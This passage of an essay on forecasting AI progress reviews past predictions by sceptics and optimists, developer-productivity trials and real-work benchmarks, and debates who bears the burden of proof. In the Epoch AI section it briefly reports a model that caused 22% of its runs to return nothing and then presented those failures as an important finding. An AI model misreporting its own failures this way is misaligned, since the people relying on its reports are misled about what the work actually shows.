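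That answer refutes LeCun's claim about the table. It is much weaker evidence against his broader view that the systems of the time understood the physical world less well than a cat does. Having a robot move a loaded table across a room would be a better test of that view.

Marcus publishes dated lists of predictions with levels of confidence. He made 17 predictions with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, and he counts 16 of them as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. If "high confidence" means about 95%, we would expect about 16 to be correct. The most important of the 17 was that nobody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025.

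Some of the other predictions were very safe. A critic of Marcus's 2024 list proposed reversing each prediction and asking whether the reversed version would have fitted the year better. Reversing "copyright lawsuits over generative AI will continue throughout the year" gives a forecast that nobody was making. Other predictions set no threshold for being wrong, such as the one that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" the technology. Marcus's predictions about technology were more accurate than those about investment. He admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He also suggested, with medium confidence, that valuations could start to fall in 2025, but a leading AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion that October.

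Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, covers ten hard tasks and runs until the end of 2027. Marcus also predicts that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that he doubted many people would still disagree in public. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. By that judgement Marcus is still right, but by a much smaller margin than he seemed to expect.

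Daniel Litt said in January 2026 that models were at about the level of a contest problem, adding that people could get better results with some work. This was probably a fair description of models at the time, but it was out of date within four months. Even enthusiasts underestimated the pace of progress that year. Alberto (2026), writing after a summer of AI proofs, imagined a future OpenAI model solving the Riemann hypothesis "next year", but Alpöge and Claude proved it in November.

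### Aaronson's account of his own error

In 2009 Aaronson told Eliezer Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might well take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson looks back on that statement and asks what he should have done differently.

Aaronson says in his defence that hardly anyone foresaw what neural networks would do after 2012, and that Yudkowsky did not expect progress to come from making them larger. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that would have let him predict it. In 2014 it occurred to him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed the experts had some good reason he didn't know about for not trying this.

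But he thinks he made a real mistake in demanding evidence only from people who expected dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay the same. He concludes that nobody should use "radical ignorance" as an excuse to assume, in practice, that little will change.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose that in 2009 someone was unsure whether human-level AI would take one year or ten thousand, and gave equal probability to each power of ten in between. The chance that it would arrive within 15 years is then

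$$\frac{\log_{10}15}{\log_{10}10{,}000}\approx 0.29.$$

Someone that uncertain should have taken the possibility of early success very seriously. The same beliefs can be expressed as "it could take thousands of years" or "there is a 29% chance of it by 2024", but only the second sounds like a reason to prepare.

Mikhail Belkin, who helped discover double descent, replied to the post that researchers had thought they understood learning theory, and that the theory had suggested such progress should be impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future. This matches Huszár's account of how the field interpreted its lack of guarantees. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that Ray Kurzweil's forecasts had looked wildly optimistic to him and seemed to rest on little more than extending exponential curves, yet had proved more accurate than his own.

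### Forecasts that expected too much

Minsky, who doubted that perceptrons with many layers would be useful, was far more hopeful about AI in general. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, a forecast that was wrong by at least four decades. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so a network could match their reading of images without replacing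 them. Marcus predicted with high confidence that AI would replace few if any radiologists in 2025.

Many people in the industry expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that programmers got useful agents but most other workers did not. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what companies had promised. One bad year cannot establish that claim, which is much stronger than anything on his list for 2025.

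Companies have also announced successes too early. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found already published solutions, and the executive deleted the post. Seven months later another OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture. Bloom wrote part of the mathematicians' commentary on that result and predicted "similar successes in many other areas of mathematics".

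Optimistic forecasts often predict the right development too early. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as misses. The report's *Predictions* attributes the misses mainly to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This happened later, but the report still counts the prediction as a miss because it holds that a forecast must be capable of being wrong about timing.

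### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they use it. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, described in *Linkpost METR measuring the impact of early 2025 AI*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from their own open-source projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

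In one trial, developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. It made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger gains than the developers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that the new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

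METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks, and one avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

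Suppose that AI saves 80% of the time on 30% of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest, and that all tasks take equally long without it. The true saving is 27.5%, but if the developer keeps the first kind of task out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

METR therefore thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit, and concludes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models do seem to speed developers up materially. The first trial is still good evidence about the tools of early 2025. It is also a reason for caution about the very large gains some developers now report, because developers in that trial were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

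### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference between test scores and useful work by giving models its staff's tasks. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand over his tasks and the models failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger trial with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Graders held the models to the same standards as employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to a model.

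The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the score does not mean that they did two thirds of the job. The models tended to satisfy the easier requirements. They proposed promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

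The November round tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. But Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of test scores. If the graders were equally strict in both rounds, the best average rose by 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

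The Remote Labor Index measures something similar with paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better software around the newer models may explain part of that gain. On this evidence, sceptics were right to say in 2026 that AI could not yet do most freelance work, but wrong if they expected the success rate to stay at 2.5%.

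### Which misses people remember

Nobody has a complete list of predictions about language models, and the famous ones are a biased sample. Suppose critics make 1,000 claims that models will not do something by the end of the year, and 90% are correct. People have little reason to repeat the 900 correct claims, but they can quote each of the 100 wrong ones, with a name and date, to embarrass the critic who made it. A reader who sees only those 100 will think sceptics are always wrong.

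Lists of what models cannot do have the opposite bias, because people remove items once models can do them. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Dropping the task kept the trial useful, but the finding that "no model passed any task" partly reflects which tasks were left.

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for well-known tests. By the end of 2025, models could resolve 81% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but agents did little for most office workers that year. Sceptics who predicted a low score were wrong, but those who predicted that a high score would change little outside programming were more accurate.

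Contests such as Steinhardt's avoid the first bias, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and count every answer. In these contests, good forecasters badly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022. By 2025, however, the median forecasts of test scores were mostly close, so the earlier misses do not justify adding a standard correction to every forecast. When a score has a visible trend, extending the trend is a sensible starting point, and anyone who expects it to stop soon should give a reason.

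The record is less clear for jobs and the wider economy. Hinton and the promoters of AI agents expected change too soon, yet even bullish forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. A model's ability to do a task is therefore a poor guide to when it will replace the people who do it, and slow replacement is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

Claims that a model will *never* do something have fared badly when anyone could test the task by typing it in, as with LeCun's table example and Bender and Koller's arithmetic example. We can't say what share of such claims have failed, because what people remember is biased. But one clear success by a model is enough to refute a "never", no matter how many of the critic's other predictions came true.

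Accuracy over a few years may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 contest, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Some longer-term forecasts will be settled in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will lose 6.6 bits on a logarithmic score and the experts 3.5.

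## Whether a sceptic needs a theory of limits

Some past forecasts about language models were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so the record alone doesn't settle what a sceptic has to show today. Some people think that anyone who expects language models to stop improving should explain what will stop them. Others think that predicting human-level machines within a few years is the bolder claim, and that its proponents should have to prove it. Several researchers and writers argued about this in public in 2025 and 2026, and some changed their minds.

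### Towers and balloons

Sceptics sometimes compare improving language models to building a tower to the Moon. Each new storey brings the builders closer, and a hot-air balloon gets closer still, but neither will ever arrive. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) explains why he no longer accepts this argument. Physics explains why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon, but he knows of no comparable law that limits language models. Critics have instead named things they thought models would never do, and models have since done many of them.

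Around 2021 it seemed obvious to Carlini that training a model to predict the next token would never produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down, in advance, a specific result that would change their mind. He suggests some claims that could be tested this way: models can't learn a new board game from its rules, do better than their training data, reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, or produce new knowledge. By March 2025 he considered all but the last already partly wrong. He thought new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier, but hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. The proofs of 2026 count as new knowledge under any definition that also counts most human mathematics as new.

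Carlini's statement that no law caps language models needs a qualification. The circuit theorems do limit what a transformer can compute in a single pass, but developers can use more than one. His vacuum tube example fits this better than the tower does. Physics still prevents anyone from packing a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but that limit stopped mattering to computer designers when they switched to transistors.

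Carlini wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way, but he has "no earthly idea" what it will be.

He also describes a trend that ended without any technical barrier. NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and people reasonably expected a base on the Moon. Within another five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, although physics permits it. Someone who predicted the decline in 1965, on the grounds that voters would tire of paying, would have been right without a theory of what rockets can't do.

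Wide error bars are informative only when they come with numbers. A forecaster who gives each extreme a 2% chance and one who gives each a 25% chance can both say that either extreme is possible, but they should prepare for the future very differently. Carlini gives no figure for either extreme. He does propose a contest in which a critic would try to assemble tasks that people find trivial and that no model will solve soon, and he puts the chance that the models would win within a year or two at about 70%.

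### Who has the burden of proof

Carlini is unsure who bears the burden of proof. If he claimed that someone could build a magic box that does everything better than people, he would have to show that it was possible, and "you can't prove it's impossible" would be a poor defence. On the other hand, language models kept improving as developers increased their scale by six orders of magnitude. If someone predicts that this will continue for another three, perhaps whoever disagrees should explain why.

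Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the burden of proof has shifted to the sceptics. People who distrust speculation once had good reason to dismiss forecasts of human-level AI. One well-known forecast from 2020 compared the computation used in training with the computation in a human brain, and the result varied by decades depending on which biological process was used as the model. By May 2026, Schubert could point to more direct evidence, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and how much customers were paying for AI. He thinks very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who predicts such a slowdown should have to justify it.

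Yarrow Bouchard replied beneath the essay that extrapolating a trend is empty without an account of what causes it and why that cause will persist. Extrapolating from a car that is speeding up would eventually have it travelling faster than light, and *The Economist* once jokingly calculated when razors would have fourteen blades. Another commenter, JoshYou, cited data that fast-growing software companies' growth rates typically fall by a third to a half when their revenue doubles, but OpenAI and Anthropic had so far not followed this pattern.

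Bouchard is right that a trend needs a cause, but a predicted break in the trend also needs one. We know the car will stop accelerating because we know about engines and air resistance. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the researcher who asks whether models create new concepts, debated the same issue with a forecaster who expected human-level AI soon. The forecaster pointed out that in 1995 the burden of proof lay on anyone who thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was about to fail. Benson-Tilsen answered that physics lets us work out roughly when Moore's law must end, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom.

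A court needs a burden of proof because it must reach a verdict even when neither side has proved its case. A forecaster can instead give a probability, such as 30%. Both 2% and 90% are strong claims about an uncertain event, and both need evidence. A long trend is a reason to start with a higher probability that it will continue for a while, but either side must still give reasons for a number far from that starting point.

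### What follows from not knowing what is missing

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about how soon AI will do almost anything better than people. At one point Demski put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 60%. The written part of the debate is *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025). Benson-Tilsen's argument has four steps.

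1. General intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and think.
2. Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't form a bridge by chance.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore stay fairly uninformed about when they will have them, and spread our forecast over a long period.

Demski agreed that some ideas are missing but expected them to be easier to find. He also objected that the same argument would show that a bridge is a long way off even in a country full of people trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen accepted that having people try to build a bridge makes one much more likely. But he said that we need to know what they have solved and what remains before we can predict that they will finish within a few years.

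The last step of the argument doesn't settle how much probability to give the near future, which depends on how the forecast is spread over time. Giving equal probability to each of the next hundred years puts 5% on the first five. Spreading it evenly over the powers of ten from one year to a thousand, as in the calculation about Aaronson's forecast, puts about 23% on the same five years. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work at companies like OpenAI would lead to general intelligence by 2030 below 4%. Ignorance alone doesn't support a figure that low, which also requires some confidence that the missing ideas are hard. He bases that confidence on his views that such ideas are rare even in the careers of brilliant people and that evolution found them through an enormously rich search.

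Demski expected researchers to find what is missing mainly because they had already changed their methods twice. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had learned from people's ratings as well as from text. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained on checkable answers. On Demski's account, each change raised the limit on what models could learn to do. Imitation is limited by what people can write, training on ratings by what people can recognise as good, and training on checkable answers by what a program can test. Two changes are a small sample, though, and Demski expected only one or two more before 2030 unless AI sped up the research.

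Someone at a live debate between the two men compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a remedy for every shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect other shortcomings that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can miss one and try again. A failed experiment uses up money and time but doesn't stop the research.

Retrying helps only when researchers can see that an attempt has failed. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that AI tests mostly consist of short, familiar tasks with a clear measure of success. He thought developers could keep raising their models' scores on such tests without the models ever producing a new idea. This looks less likely in mathematics than it did in 2025, because AI has since proved theorems with constructions that surprised experts. It is still a serious possibility in fields where nobody can easily check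 the work.

They also disagreed about whether the recent trend reflects progress in one method or in the whole field. Demski compared AI to water rising behind a dam that looked close to overflowing. Benson-Tilsen answered that somebody had just opened another dam upstream, meaning the training of models on human writing. He argued that this dam was now fully open, so the recent rise was a poor guide to the next one. He added that if carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and eight, it would be wrong to conclude that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but because of other inventions.

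By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He still thought AI would help researchers combine and test existing ideas much faster, even if it produced few new ideas.

### When a success shows that the task was easier than it looked

Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, argues that when a model does something impressive, people usually conclude only that the model is more generally intelligent than they had thought. They should also conclude that the task requires less general intelligence than they had thought. For example, people regarded playing chess well as a uniquely human ability until programs that could do nothing else beat everyone.

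An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a sceptic thinks that some ability, such as forming new concepts, is beyond language models, and picks a task that seems to require it. Before the test, the sceptic considers three hypotheses:

- **Low ceiling:** models lack the ability, and the task needs it.
- **No ceiling:** models can have the ability.
- **Wrong test:** models lack the ability, but the task never needed it.

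Then a model succeeds. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of success under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of success | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 60% | 5% | 0.03 | 16% |
| No ceiling | 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 42% |
| Wrong test | 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 42% |

The success makes "low ceiling" much less likely, but it cannot separate "no ceiling" from "wrong test", since success was equally likely under both. The sceptic's confidence that models lack the ability falls from 80% to 58%. If the sceptic had never considered "wrong test" and had started with 75% for "low ceiling" and 25% for "no ceiling", the same success would have cut that confidence to 27%.

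A second task can separate the remaining hypotheses if it really requires the ability. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success under "no ceiling" and 5% under each of the others. Another success would raise the probability of "no ceiling" from 42% to 85%, and a failure would lower it to 31%. The sceptic should choose this second task before the result is known. A sceptic who decides after every success that the task was the wrong test is doing what Demski worried people keep doing with "creativity", which is redefining it as whatever AI can't yet do.

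Benson-Tilsen has also asked confident forecasters what observations changed their minds. Suppose someone gave human-level AI an 80% chance of taking more than 15 years, and five years later gives it a 50% chance of arriving within the next ten. The odds on the slower outcome have fallen from 4:1 to 1:1. Roughly speaking, the evidence from those five years must have been four times as likely if human-level AI was near as if it was far off.

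A factor of four isn't extraordinary, but one success may not provide it. In the invented example, the success was eight times as likely under "no ceiling" as under "low ceiling", but only about three times as likely as under the two hypotheses on which models lack the ability, weighted by their starting probabilities. Several successes could easily exceed a factor of four together if the tasks were very different, but might not if the tasks were similar, because the same "wrong test" explanation could cover all of them.

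### What happened when people named a line

Some sceptics did what Carlini recommends. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticised people who used METR's chart to predict superhuman AI before 2030. Its author, like Aaronson in 2009, said his uncertainty was in the exponent. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he answered that it would mainly be new insights from language models, but that it would also matter if METR's results held up. In 2026 he added a note at the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" His scepticism had rested on uncertainty rather than a theory of limits, and he could change his mind when the evidence came because he had already said what would count against him.

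Another threshold is harder to judge. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen and Demski's debate thought language models were very bad at acting independently, and said that time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on *realistic* software tasks would change that view. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell within that range, although it was very imprecise. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes demonstrations in which AI completed very large programming jobs with only moderately sophisticated software around it. But those jobs were easy to check, and METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, so whether models have met the threshold depends on what counts as "realistic". The commenter could have made this easier to settle by naming a set of tasks and someone to judge the results.

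Benson-Tilsen thought such demands for concrete predictions can distract from an idea that nobody can yet state precisely, but he made some anyway. He predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science alone, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 times less. The larger figures make the prediction safer, but he explained that he had meant a model trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person has finished by the age of 40. The prediction about mathematical concepts looks the most open to challenge after the results of 2026, although "many" and "on their own" can be interpreted in different ways.

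### A rule for forecasting in ignorance

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a default for people who think they can't model AI progress. He responds to the common remark that every exponential trend eventually levels off into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. He agrees, but notes that forecasters have repeatedly predicted the levelling-off too early. For example, official forecasts predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to slow, but it kept growing at the same rate. Alexander's list of such mistakes begins with an early 2026 prediction by a team from the Wharton business school that METR's trend would flatten.

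The list includes only trends that outlasted their critics, so it can't show how often such critics are right. Alexander himself mentions a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

His default, known as Lindy's law, is that a process we know nothing else about will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. To derive it, suppose the process lasts $T$ years in total and we come across it at a random moment, $t$ years after it began. The fraction $t/T$ is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The process will last more than $x$ further years if $T$ is greater than $t+x$, which is the same as $t/T$ being less than $t/(t+x)$. So

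$$P(\text{lasting more than }x\text{ further years})=\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

Alexander uses the example of a geyser with a sign that shows the time since its last eruption. If the sign shows ten minutes, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is $1-10/70$, or 86%. If it shows 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

When $x$ equals $t$, the formula gives 50%, so the median remaining time equals the age. (The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long remaining times.) Alexander dates the rapid improvement of AI from 2019, so the trend is seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it ends within two more years is $2/9$, or 22%. Counting from 2017 instead gives 18%, so the starting date makes little difference. Alexander admits he isn't sure what the formula's assumptions mean in the case of AI.

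Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies the same rule to the argument that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was introduced nine years earlier, so the rule gives a chance of $1-9/12$, or 25%, that a comparable invention arrives within three years. For an advance comparable to modern deep learning, which the post dates from 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. So even a sceptic who is right that a new paradigm is needed should take seriously the possibility that it arrives in the next few years.

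The answer depends heavily on how big a change the sceptic has in mind. Alexander lists several landmarks, and the rule gives a different wait for each:

| Size of the change needed | Age in 2026 | Wait for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months |
| Training on people's ratings (2022) | 4 years | 16 months |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years |
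| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years |

A sceptic could also apply the rule to the goal of building human-level AI, which researchers have pursued since about 1956. After seventy years without success, the rule gives a 25% chance of success in the next 23 years and a 50% chance in the next seventy. The rule doesn't specify whether to count from the invention of the transformer or from the start of the field.

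Ignoring everything except age can also be a serious mistake. In January 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so the rule gave a chance of $1/167$, or 0.6%, that someone would prove it within a year. One surprise doesn't refute a probability, but the rule suits someone who knows only a problem's age, and people already knew more than that about AI and mathematics.

The 25% is also the chance of *some* invention as important as the transformer, which might not be the one that human-level AI needs. If only half of such inventions would be enough, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is enough is 12.5%. Alexander expects companies to exploit a new method quickly because they already have the computing power to train it at full scale. That would shorten the delay after the right invention, but it wouldn't make the next invention more likely to be the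 right one.

Alexander's argument does succeed against the inference from "current methods are not enough" to "human-level AI is decades away". That inference also needs a reason to think the next method will be slow to arrive. Alexander says sceptics should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law as the default. Sceptics can reasonably answer that the law gives several defaults and that choosing among them already takes some knowledge of AI.

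In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander himself gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. By these figures, such AI is as likely to arrive by 2027 as after 2045 or never.

### Doubting the effects instead of the abilities

A sceptic can expect models to keep improving and still doubt that they will transform society soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will matter more for society. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicted that the economic and social effects would take decades.

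This position needs evidence about hospitals, regulators and companies rather than a theory of what language models can't do, and that evidence could change. Kapoor and colleagues themselves ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing, and how regulators could work faster. Their opponents expect a sufficiently capable AI to remove most of these obstacles itself. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which delays come from slow decisions that better advice might speed up, and which come from things like the time a disease takes to respond to treatment.

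They also claim that models' ability at open-ended tasks is falling further behind their ability at tasks whose results are easy to check. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so this claim can be refuted in a way that a general appeal to "bottlenecks" cannot.

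The philosopher Dan Williams defends a similar outlook, which he calls responsible AI scepticism. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes his target as the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world almost at once. He doubts this partly because predictions of the largest and fastest change in history should start with a low probability. But he grants that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive. He thinks the best of them show at most that the change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that its direction will be different.

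Williams's low starting probability raises the same difficulty as Alexander's rule. "The fastest transformation in history" sounds very unlikely, while "a trend that has lasted seven years lasts another five" doesn't, although enthusiasts think the second could cause the first. Starting from a low probability is reasonable as long as evidence can change it. Williams cites METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. Carlini said he would take the possibility of rapid growth less seriously if nobody showed, within a year or two, how to use current models to train better ones. METR's finding weakens that reason for doubt, though it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

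### What each claim requires

A sceptic needs a theory of limits only to claim that language models will *never* do something. The theory has to cover the systems people use, including the text a model writes for itself, the programs it can run and any further training. Showing that no model has done a task yet isn't enough, because that is also true of any task models will first manage next month.

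Someone who forecasts failure should give a task, a date, a probability and a reason to expect that progress will fall short by then. The reason can be economic. Demski cites an estimate that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. He thinks this growth can't continue past 2030 without something extreme, because it would require trillions of dollars and enormous amounts of electricity. He therefore expects the yearly chance of superhuman AI to fall sharply after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. A sceptic can accept this reasoning and predict slower progress in the 2030s without believing that transformers have any particular weakness.

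Someone who suspends judgement can appeal to uncertainty, but has to apply it to early success as well as late success. If nobody knows which ideas are missing, nobody knows that there are many of them. This person should be willing to give a rough range of dates, act on the early dates as well as the late ones, and say what evidence would narrow the range.

How much support optimists need also depends on how much they claim. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI capabilities "will not permanently stop here". That needs very little support, because anyone denying it would have to claim that further progress is impossible. He also expects AI to do approximately everything better than people within our natural lifetimes, which needs much more. Giving this a 60% chance of happening within five years needs more still. The forecaster has to argue either that current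 methods are enough or that researchers will find better ones in time, and has to say which successes were evidence of general ability rather than of easy tasks. Anyone who also expects the world to change as quickly as the models do needs evidence about the world. Someone who predicts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, for example, has to explain how clinical trials would get faster.
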